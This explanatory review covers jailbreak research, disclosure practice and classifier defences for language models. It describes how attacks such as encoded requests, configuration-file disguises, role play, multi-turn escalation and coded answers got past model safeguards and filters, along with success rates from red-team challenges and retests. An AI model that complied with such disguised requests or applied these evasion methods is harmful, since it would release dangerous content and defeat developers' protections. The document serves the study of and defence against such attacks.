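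Storytelling worked best, which supports the idea that the story contributes much of Deceptive Delight's effect. Unit 42 concludes that multi-turn attacks were generally more effective than single-message ones, but it compared the two strongest multi-turn techniques it knew with the average of six single-message techniques, some of which hardly worked. It acknowledges that this selection may have biased the comparison.

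By late 2024, DAN prompts usually failed, which Unit 42 attributes to training aimed at known attacks. Crescendo still worked almost as often as Bad Likert Judge, even though Microsoft had disclosed Crescendo seven months earlier and Unit 42 had not yet published Bad Likert Judge. Most of these products had apparently gained little protection from Microsoft's disclosure.

Bad Likert Judge's 45.9% success rate on products also falls between its rates of about 75% on models without filters and roughly 8% on models with the strongest filters. The models, prompts and subjects differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many products either had no filters or had set them well below the maximum. A company choosing a chat product could not assume that the filters available for the underlying model were switched on.

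Users' data was safer. Attempts to extract personal information from the products never succeeded, and only one product revealed material from its training data.

### Why Unit 42 named no models

In all three posts, Unit 42 says it did not name the models it tested because it could not test every model or product and did not want to create a false impression of particular companies. The concern is reasonable, because readers might assume that a company missing from the list had a safer model.

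But Unit 42 could have dealt with this by explaining how it chose the models. Anonymity also prevents customers from avoiding Model 6, which answered most harmful requests without any jailbreak, and prevents other researchers from repeating the test on a later version to see whether its developer has improved it. Unit 42 was inconsistent too, since it later named DeepSeek when it tried its techniques on that company's models.

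In its posts on the two techniques, Unit 42 does not mention telling the developers of the affected models. It did share the findings with members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, so that they could protect their customers. The developers may have learned of the attacks privately, but there is no public record of what any of them knew or changed.

Unit 42's advice also helps its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, commercially. In its post on web products, Unit 42 recommends its own security assessment and Palo Alto Networks' software for controlling employees' use of AI. This does not make the advice wrong, and Unit 42 also suggests filters from OpenAI and Microsoft in the same post. Microsoft's researchers also concluded that output filters were the best defence against multi-turn attacks.

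Some of the advice has less evidence behind it. For Deceptive Delight, Unit 42 recommends a system message that limits the permitted subjects, gives the model a suitable role and adds safety reminders before and after the user's text. Unit 42 tested none of these measures. Similar reminders had made little difference on several of Microsoft's Crescendo tasks.

### Mozilla's bounty programme

In June 2024, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched 0DIN (0Day Investigative Network), a bounty programme for flaws in AI models. Mozilla's *0Din* (2024) explains that researchers must report flaws privately and that 0DIN verifies each report before paying for it.

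In October 2024 the programme's manager published a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Figueroa (2024), in *ChatGPT-4o Guardrail Jailbreak*, describes hiding a request for attack code in a standard computer encoding, then having the model decode and follow it. He argues that the model checked each step separately and did not assess the safety of the whole task. The attack is also a clear case of mismatched generalization, like the encoded requests that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4. In a second example, which used emojis, Figueroa credited Pliny with popularizing the method.

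Figueroa advised developers to decode encoded text before checking it, to judge multi-step tasks as a whole and to look for patterns typical of attack code. The first two would be mechanism-level fixes if they worked for every encoding and every sequence of steps. He did not report a success rate or say when 0DIN told OpenAI or what OpenAI changed.

SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak* provides the only evidence of a fix. Its reporter could not reproduce either example and concluded that OpenAI had patched them. He may be right, but the article includes neither the number of attempts nor a confirmation from OpenAI. A few failed attempts could be due to chance, and a patch might have blocked only the published wording.

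The programme's current rules link publication to a fix more clearly. Under terms dated October 2026, 0DIN contacts the developer after agreeing a contract with the researcher, and the developer can choose to receive the full report. 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model only once it decides that the flaw no longer has a material effect on mainstream models. For flaws in applications, it sets a deadline of up to 120 days if the developer responds. Model flaws have no deadline because they are difficult to fix, but this means a report could stay private indefinitely.

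In August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, and offered paying customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the hidden reports. For a public report, customers can also buy the full prompts and a way to detect them, according to 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Apocalyptic Scenario" Tactic*. Customers can use this information to protect themselves before a developer has fixed the model. But 0DIN earns money from reports that the public cannot see, and it alone decides when a flaw has been fixed well enough to publish. That decision would be easier to trust if each public entry included test results from before and after the fix.

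### HiddenLayer's Policy Puppetry

On 24 April 2025 the AI security company HiddenLayer announced a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry. McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, explain that the user writes a prompt that looks like a configuration file, so that the model treats it as rules to obey. They combined this with role play and altered spelling, both of which were common in publicly shared prompts.

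Like Skeleton Key, the disguise lets a user set rules that only the operator or developer should control. HiddenLayer described it as the first attack to work on nearly all leading models since developers had begun training them to rank instructions by authority. A model that has learned this ranking can still fail if it mistakes a user's text for something with more authority.

McCauley and colleagues list 21 products and models from eight providers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and report that the attack worked on all of them. Three of the more advanced reasoning models required small changes to the prompt. The announcement does not include success rates, numbers of attempts or an assessment of whether the answers were accurate. TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025) quotes McCauley as saying that the team developed the prompt on GPT-4o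 and was surprised when it worked on practically all the other models.

The announcement exaggerates how new the technique was. It says earlier jailbreaks were not universal and almost never worked across models, but Microsoft had reported ten months earlier that Skeleton Key worked on seven models from six companies. It also claims that anyone with a keyboard could now have complete control over any model, which a list of successful examples cannot show.

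HiddenLayer published working prompts with the announcement and did not say whether it had warned the developers. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to 'Policy Puppetry' Prompt Injection Attack* includes no response from the developers.

On its page for customers, HiddenLayer argues that developers would find the flaw extremely difficult to fix because it comes from the models' training data. They could retrain the model, which might suppress one trick while enabling another, or try to remove the relevant material from the training data, which HiddenLayer considers unrealistic. The company then recommends its own monitoring product.

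Developers could also screen inputs and outputs with classifiers of their own, an obvious third option that the argument omits. HiddenLayer's announcement demonstrates the company's product detecting the attack, so a filter could evidently recognise at least some versions. Retraining may also be more promising than HiddenLayer suggests, since Guo and colleagues later used it to make a model more resistant to forged system messages.

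### Names without rates, and rates without names

To check whether a developer has fixed a jailbreak, an outsider needs to know which model was vulnerable and how often the attack worked before the fix. The security companies provided one or the other:

| Disclosure | Models or products named | Success rates given | Says developers had advance notice | Public evidence of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
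| Deceptive Delight, October 2024 | No | Yes | No | None |
| 0DIN's encoding jailbreak, October 2024 | Yes | No | No | A reporter could not reproduce it |
| Bad Likert Judge, December 2024 | No | Yes | No | None |
| Policy Puppetry, April 2025 | Yes | No | No | None |
| CERT/CC's two jailbreaks, April 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | A general statement by CERT/CC |

The last row is a useful comparison because the CERT Coordination Center coordinates disclosures and sells no AI security product. Its notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists the affected products and the date it contacted each company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek had seven weeks' notice, while X had 17 days.

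CERT/CC's record does not establish what the companies fixed. CERT/CC says that various vendors provided statements and altered their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek said the report described a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised only to keep improving its models' protection.

### Why developers rarely confirm a fix

The developers share responsibility for these gaps, because many of them do not treat a jailbreak as a security flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, though only 8% of those that supply models lacked one. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them.

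Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. OpenAI excluded some AI problems because developers cannot fix them directly. These are sensible reasons not to pay for every prompt that makes a chatbot produce output it shouldn't. But a company that does not treat a reported problem as a security flaw has less reason to record when it received the report, what it changed and whether the change worked.

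In an earlier case, in December 2023, the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of software flaws, reported a way around ChatGPT's restrictions on describing pictures. OpenAI replied that its bounty programme didn't cover this type of flaw but that it would pass the report to the appropriate team. The Zero Day Initiative still published an advisory, which named the product and included OpenAI's answer and the dates.

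Some developers have since created separate programmes for problems that do not fit the usual definition of a security flaw. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers cases where an attacker's text takes over another person's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Reports must show that the attack works at least 50% of the time on a known product.

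## Classifiers that screen all inputs and outputs

Developers who fix jailbreaks one technique at a time have to start again with each new disclosure. After 2024, leading companies put more effort into screening for dangerous content, regardless of the technique used. A filter that detects instructions for making a nerve agent can block them whether the user tried to get them through hundreds of invented exchanges, a gradual conversation or a request that the model amend its safety rules.

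Anthropic turned to classifiers after training gave disappointing results. Developers commonly collect successful attacks and train the model to refuse them, but Sharma and colleagues note that this left models open to many-shot jailbreaking and other universal attacks. In their own early experiments, such training did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to code. Their alternative, Constitutional Classifiers, made public in early 2025, leaves the chat model unchanged and adds one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Microsoft's Prompt Shields already screened inputs for signs of a jailbreak, but Anthropic's classifiers look mainly for forbidden subject matter.

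### Building the classifiers from written rules

The name comes from the "constitution", a list in plain language of the kinds of content that the classifiers should allow and block. Anthropic builds the classifiers in four steps:

1. **Write the rules.** The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, for example, but allows explanations of school chemistry and household products.
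2. **Generate examples.** A model without safety training writes questions on every item in the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. **Vary the examples.** Models translate and paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones, including long prompts and multi-turn conversations.
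4. **Train the classifiers.** The researchers fine-tune two language models on the results, along with harmless text that they collected from contractors to limit over-refusal.

If a new danger emerges, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks to arrive.

The input classifier can read the whole prompt before it decides, but the output classifier has to judge an answer that is still being written. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the first three estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The user never sees the third token, even though the classifier would have changed its mind by then. What matters in use is therefore the highest estimate so far:

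**Pₜ = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)**

Here *pₜ* is the estimate after *t* tokens. Training on *Pₜ* teaches the classifier to avoid brief false alarms, but it can be unstable because only the highest estimate gets corrected each time. The researchers therefore trained on a mixture:

**(1 − ω) pₜ + ω Pₜ**

They started with ω at 0, which uses only the current estimate, and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

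This output classifier does not process the prompt, so the examples in a many-shot attack cannot weaken it as they weaken the chat model. Its main weakness is that it can miss disguised answers, so the input classifier also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model.

### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part over two months. Each participant looked for one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI judge accepted an answer if its score for detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

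The participants submitted 113 reports, and none of the jailbreaks got the model to answer all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five. Anthropic usually describes the effort as "over 3,000 hours", which is the low end of an estimate centred on 4,720 hours.

One reported jailbreak seemed completely successful at first because an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

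To see what each layer contributed, the researchers replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system:

| System | ASR (share of sampled prompts) |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training rarely gave a harmful answer, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the classifiers. Safety training made little difference against these prompts, and the classifiers provided most of the protection.

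In the most successful reports, participants reworded a question until it looked innocent, or got very long answers that earned points from the judge for their length. Sharma and colleagues therefore think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. The most successful reports did not use many-shot jailbreaking or Pliny's "God-Mode" prompt, which both ask openly for harmful content and work on models without classifiers.

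The researchers also considered how much partial success would help someone who needed the model at every step of a long process. Their best participant got full detail on six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps, and partial answers were useless, the chance of completing all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Under the researchers' model, which gave partial answers some value, the classifiers could still reduce the danger by several orders of magnitude. They present this as an illustration because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

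The prototype was unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

### A version that customers could use

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. This version covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. No single way of altering a prompt worked on all ten test questions.

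The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable among chemistry questions, so it mainly affects students and chemists. Running the classifiers increased the compute needed to generate answers by 23.7%.

The 4.4% may be somewhat too low, because the researchers used their own collection of jailbreaks to choose the thresholds. They also fixed the prompts in advance, while a real attacker can learn from each refusal.

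### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack the classifiers through a public website. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and the classifiers did not change while it ran. Of the 13,960 people who tried it, 339 got past at least one question. Those 339 spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The second method needed substantial changes for some questions and required parts of the answer to the last one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The successful approaches included role play and ways of disguising harmful words, techniques that were already familiar before 2025.

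The result is consistent with the earlier test, in which nobody succeeded, because the prototype was far stricter. The usable version was broken within a week when hundreds of people tried.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic judge told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. In real use, the company could also investigate accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and update the classifiers when it found a weakness.

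### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's later testing found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering it in pieces through harmless text. They could also get an answer past the output classifier, which checked answers without the question, by having the model reply in coded language that looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a replacement.

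Its main change is to judge the answer together with the question. Suppose a customer of the bookshop from the first section asks the assistant to call the murderer in a novel "the umbrella" and then to say who left the umbrella in the hall. The answer alone is just a sentence about an umbrella, so a filter needs the question as well to detect that the assistant is giving away the ending.

Reading everything with a larger classifier cost 50% more than the old pair of classifiers, so the researchers added a cheaper first stage. Its job is to decide which conversations need a closer look. Because it does not refuse anything itself, it can afford many false alarms. In the final version, this first stage is a *probe*, a very simple classifier that reads the chat model's internal activity as it writes. The chat model has already computed that activity, so the probe costs almost nothing. If the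 probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the conversation and the system combines the two scores:

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

Combining a probe with a classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes, whereas two ordinary classifiers more often fail on the same attack.

The researchers compared four systems by offering rewards for jailbreaks, again using eight questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

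| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Participants found four jailbreaks that drew answers to all eight questions from the system with the old pair of classifiers. They found one that did so with the single classifier and none with either two-stage system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5.

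The new system's clearest achievement is that it uses less compute. If the old pair of classifiers added about as much compute as the 23.7% measured in 2025, the new system would add less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper compares the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported a year earlier, but its own table puts the old pair at 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

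The evidence that the final version is harder to break is also weak. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but by chance would produce one or none roughly 12% of the time. At the rate of either intermediate system, they would produce one or none nearly half the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in the version with two ordinary classifiers, though with substantial effort.

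### Biology filters at OpenAI and cyber filters at Google

OpenAI also uses two stages for biological risks. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the first as a fast classifier that determines "whether or not the content is related to biology". Only content classified as related to biology goes to a second check, which takes more compute. Anthropic's first stage screens for harmful exchanges, while OpenAI's screens for a subject, which is simpler to recognise in plain language. The drawback is that every biology student's question also has to go through the second check.

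Google's work on probes for Gemini dealt with cyberattacks and contributed to probes that the company now runs in its products. Over-refusal is harder to avoid in cyber filters, because a programmer repairing a security flaw and a criminal exploiting it may ask nearly the same question. The classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 had this problem.

Some of these defences are now common enough that FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of measures developers already use.

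### Why coverage stops at a few subjects

Anthropic focused its classifiers on weapons because a jailbreak there could give non-experts abilities that only specialists have now, and because experts can describe fairly precisely what a non-expert would need to know. It would be much harder to write rules that separate political misinformation from ordinary argument, or a violent story from incitement to violence.

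False alarms also add up across filters. Twenty filters for twenty subjects, each wrongly blocking 0.05% of requests, could together wrongly block as many as 1% if each blocked different requests.

As a result, protection is very uneven. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of its red team said that companies had made their models more robust for only a subset of misuse requests. The team needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for less heavily defended requests. A model can therefore look very robust in its developer's safety report, yet people may post examples of its toxic output soon after release.

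Many of the 2024 demonstrations involve subjects these classifiers don't cover. Crescendo's articles on climate change and a politician's health, the insults in Anthropic's many-shot tests and most of Unit 42's categories have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction. Users still depend on the model's own training and on general-purpose filters for these subjects, and the filters vary by product.

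### Patching as a standing process

New jailbreaks keep appearing, so developers need a regular supply of reports and a routine for acting on them. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for universal jailbreaks that get models to help with weapons. These programmes pay for methods that work across a set of questions, so one report can reveal a general weakness.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote, argues that these two companies were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Their programmes require researchers to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grading scheme they cannot see, and researchers may not publish without permission. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He and his co-author report that, even with FAR.AI's contacts, companies dispute how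 serious a finding is, set their own timetable and do not guarantee a fix.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes what a more complete process could look like. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. This one is for a hypothetical developer that collects new jailbreaks from its output classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme. The developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay. It adds them all to the training data and updates both the chat model and its classifiers every 24 hours.

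Meanwhile, a red team keeps attacking the system. The developer records how long each member takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests, adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, and uses a model of attackers' behaviour to convert the total into an estimate of risk. The developer has to act before the estimate passes the agreed limit, by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for this, a figure they call arbitrary.

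The value of quick repair is easiest to see with some simple arithmetic. Suppose people discover new universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of *r* per day, and each one works for *d* days before the developer closes it. The share of the time in which at least one is open is:

**1 − e^(−rd)**

With invented numbers, if someone finds a jailbreak every 20 days on average, *r* is 0.05:

| Days until repair | Share of time with a jailbreak open |
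|---|---|
| 60 | 95% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 1 | 5% |

In this example, the filter is equally easy to break in every row, and only the repair time changes. A better filter lowers the discovery rate, *r*. Because the formula depends on *r* multiplied by *d*, halving *r* helps exactly as much as halving the repair time, *d*. Fast repair is especially useful against someone who needs the model's help for weeks, since their jailbreak is likely to stop working partway through.

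The calculation leaves out the time between someone discovering a jailbreak and the developer learning of it. A daily update does nothing against a method that its discoverer keeps secret and the classifiers miss. The calculation also assumes that each repair works. Retraining of the kind tested in the Rapid Response study might work, but a hurried text-level fix might not. Daily updates would also give a developer little time to check each one for over-refusal. Clymer and colleagues propose the 24-hour cycle as part of an example, not as evidence that any company works that fast.

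### Universal jailbreaks in screened systems

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For some models and subjects, its experts now need more time to find one. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, puts the increase between model generations at about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

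Several hours is a serious obstacle for a novice but a minor one for a skilled and determined group. The AISI talk put the time at about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others'. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the Institute as saying the difference is "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" goes into the safeguards. If so, companies with weaker safeguards could catch up using existing methods. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses.

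The elaborate disguises that get past classifiers also tend to confuse the chat model and worsen its answers, which once gave developers another reason for comfort. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, one such jailbreak cut its score from 74.2% to 32.3% and another cut it to 49%.

That effect shrinks as models improve. In another Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, but the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. The strongest attack barely affected the quality of the model's answers, and it got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers nearly every time in a test with 25 harmful biology questions. Zhu and colleagues advise developers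 who argue that a model is safe not to count on jailbreaks making it less capable.

### Anthropic's release pause

A developer can also delay a model's release if it doubts its classifiers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches.

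Amodei wrote that Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. The release pause applies only to new models, so people can still use existing models with their current classifiers. How long the pause lasts depends on when Anthropic considers the improved classifiers good enough.

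## Retests of known techniques on the models of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Unit 42 tested Crescendo, Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported in *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* that all three techniques worked. DeepSeek was not among the organisations that Microsoft's researchers had warned about Crescendo before publishing it, but by January all three techniques were public, and Crescendo had been public for nine months.

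Crescendo produced forbidden answers on every subject Unit 42 tried, including drugs, hate speech and violence. Deceptive Delight needed very few changes. Bad Likert Judge at first produced only a general overview of malware, and Unit 42 had to send more messages to get usable code, so a tester who stopped at the first answer might have recorded a failure.

Unit 42 called the success rates significant but gave no figures. It tested a publicly downloadable distilled model, meaning one trained to imitate a larger model. It saw no reason to think the version on DeepSeek's website would respond differently, but a website can have filters that a downloaded model lacks.

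FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) describes a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek had apparently not made the easiest kind of fix, which is to block a published prompt. Unskilled attackers could get past the new model's safeguards with success rates of 98% to 100% in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

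### FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a much wider retest, covering leading models from four companies. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 place the harmful request inside something else, such as a role play or an unfinished document. Another 21 add something to the request, such as a false claim of authority or a few invented exchanges like those in many-shot jailbreaking. The other 23 either change the request's form, by encoding or translating it, or send a fixed follow-up message after the model's first answer.

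These techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced tester put together. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They first tried each combination on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on half, on the full 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of those 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

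| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, from SpaceX's AI division, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert does not seem to have found weaknesses that the random search missed. Both methods worked best on the same models and subjects, and the expert mainly left out techniques that added little. Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning setting, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak.

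Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had no universal jailbreaks either.

### What the prices and zeros mean

The prices cover only the cost of sending requests to the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They also depend on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of only $24 for a cyberattack jailbreak on Grok 4.5, which makes cyberattacks the model's weakest area. That figure appears to be the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found.

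Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker tries each combination on a few requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. The estimate also accounts for ten versions of one trick being less useful than ten different tricks. By this method, a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in the four areas where the researchers found any, with cyberattacks the most expensive. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. The order of the models stayed the same however the researchers varied the calculation, so the ranking is more dependable than the dollar amounts.

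The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share of all combinations that work is probably below 0.3%, and the figure is roughly what it would cost to find a working one if the share were 0.3%. A longer search that also found nothing would raise the figure even if the model stayed the same.

The test also left out adaptive attacks, which revise a prompt according to how the model responds. This excludes Crescendo in its usual form, in which the user writes each message in response to the model's last answer. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out because of their cost, and acknowledged that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to prompts written in advance.

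Errors by the automatic judge probably made the number of universal jailbreaks too low. After a human review, the researchers estimated that the judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. At those rates, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would have a recorded success rate of about 69%:

**0.90 × 76.4% + 0.10 × 2.3% ≈ 69%**

In biology, the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. This estimate is rough, because the judge's error rate may differ between attacks, and some biological jailbreaks did pass the threshold on an older version of Grok. But it makes the absence of biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less reassuring.

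The same problem probably doesn't explain the zeros for the strongest models. When people checked 100 randomly chosen responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no real jailbreaks.

### Patched wording and surviving mechanisms

Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the techniques they borrowed because they expected the underlying mechanisms to carry over to new models better than the published prompts would. For instance, if the bookshop from the first section blocked every message that mentions a school quiz, a customer could still ask for the novel's ending as a crossword clue.

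The leaderboard does not measure how much the rewriting helped, because the researchers did not report results for the original wording. *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails*, by the security vendor F5, provides some evidence. F5 found that models resisted public collections of attacks substantially better than new variations of the same attacks. It also cites a study of filters in which Qwen3Guard-8B detected about 91% of the attacks in public tests but only 33.8% of those it had not encountered before.

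Companies' models therefore differ on the three tests of whether a jailbreak is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed against the published text of at least one jailbreak. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may block many published prompts, but they failed when FAR.AI rebuilt the same ideas in new words. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the rebuilt attacks too, which is the best evidence so far that a developer can do more than block specific wording.

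It is less clear that Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the weaknesses themselves. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. Much of that protection comes from classifiers that detect dangerous subjects. A model behind such a classifier may still comply with a request that uses role play or a false claim of authority, but this would show only on subjects the classifier does not cover.

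### Whether protection survives a new version

The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model. SpaceX's AI division may have added protection specifically for biology. However, the judge missed so many real jailbreaks in that area that a fairly small improvement could also have pushed all ten below the threshold.

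A larger study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), tested three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and fraud to cyberattacks and child safety. An uncensored AI model wrote the attacks, and five judge models from different companies assessed every apparent success. An attack counted as a success only if at least four judges agreed that the answer was harmful.

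The attacks worked in different ways:

- **Tree search** writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and rewrites them according to the model's replies. Like Crescendo, it adapts to the target.
- **Iterative refinement** repeatedly rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Microsoft used this attack, under the name PAIR, as a comparison for Crescendo.
- **Persuasion** rewrites the request once, for example by giving it a professional purpose, and never uses the model's reply. Skeleton Key's claim that the users were trained researchers is similar.
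- **Fixed templates** include encodings, a few invented examples and role play in the style of "Do Anything Now".

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The rates are shares of attempts. The rates for iterative refinement are harder to compare with the others because Franco ran that attack on only part of the request set.

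Fixed templates, the oldest style of public jailbreak, almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models, so Anthropic's defences against them had clearly lasted. Resistance to persuasion weakened between the two models. On the same 7,826 requests, persuasion succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against its successor, Fable 5.1. When the requests were about psychological manipulation, persuasion combined with tree search succeeded in 45.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1.

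Fable 5.1 did improve on child-safety requests, where tree search succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 10.2% for Fable 5. Anthropic may have worked on that weakness while another change made the model easier to persuade, but Franco had no information about the model's training.

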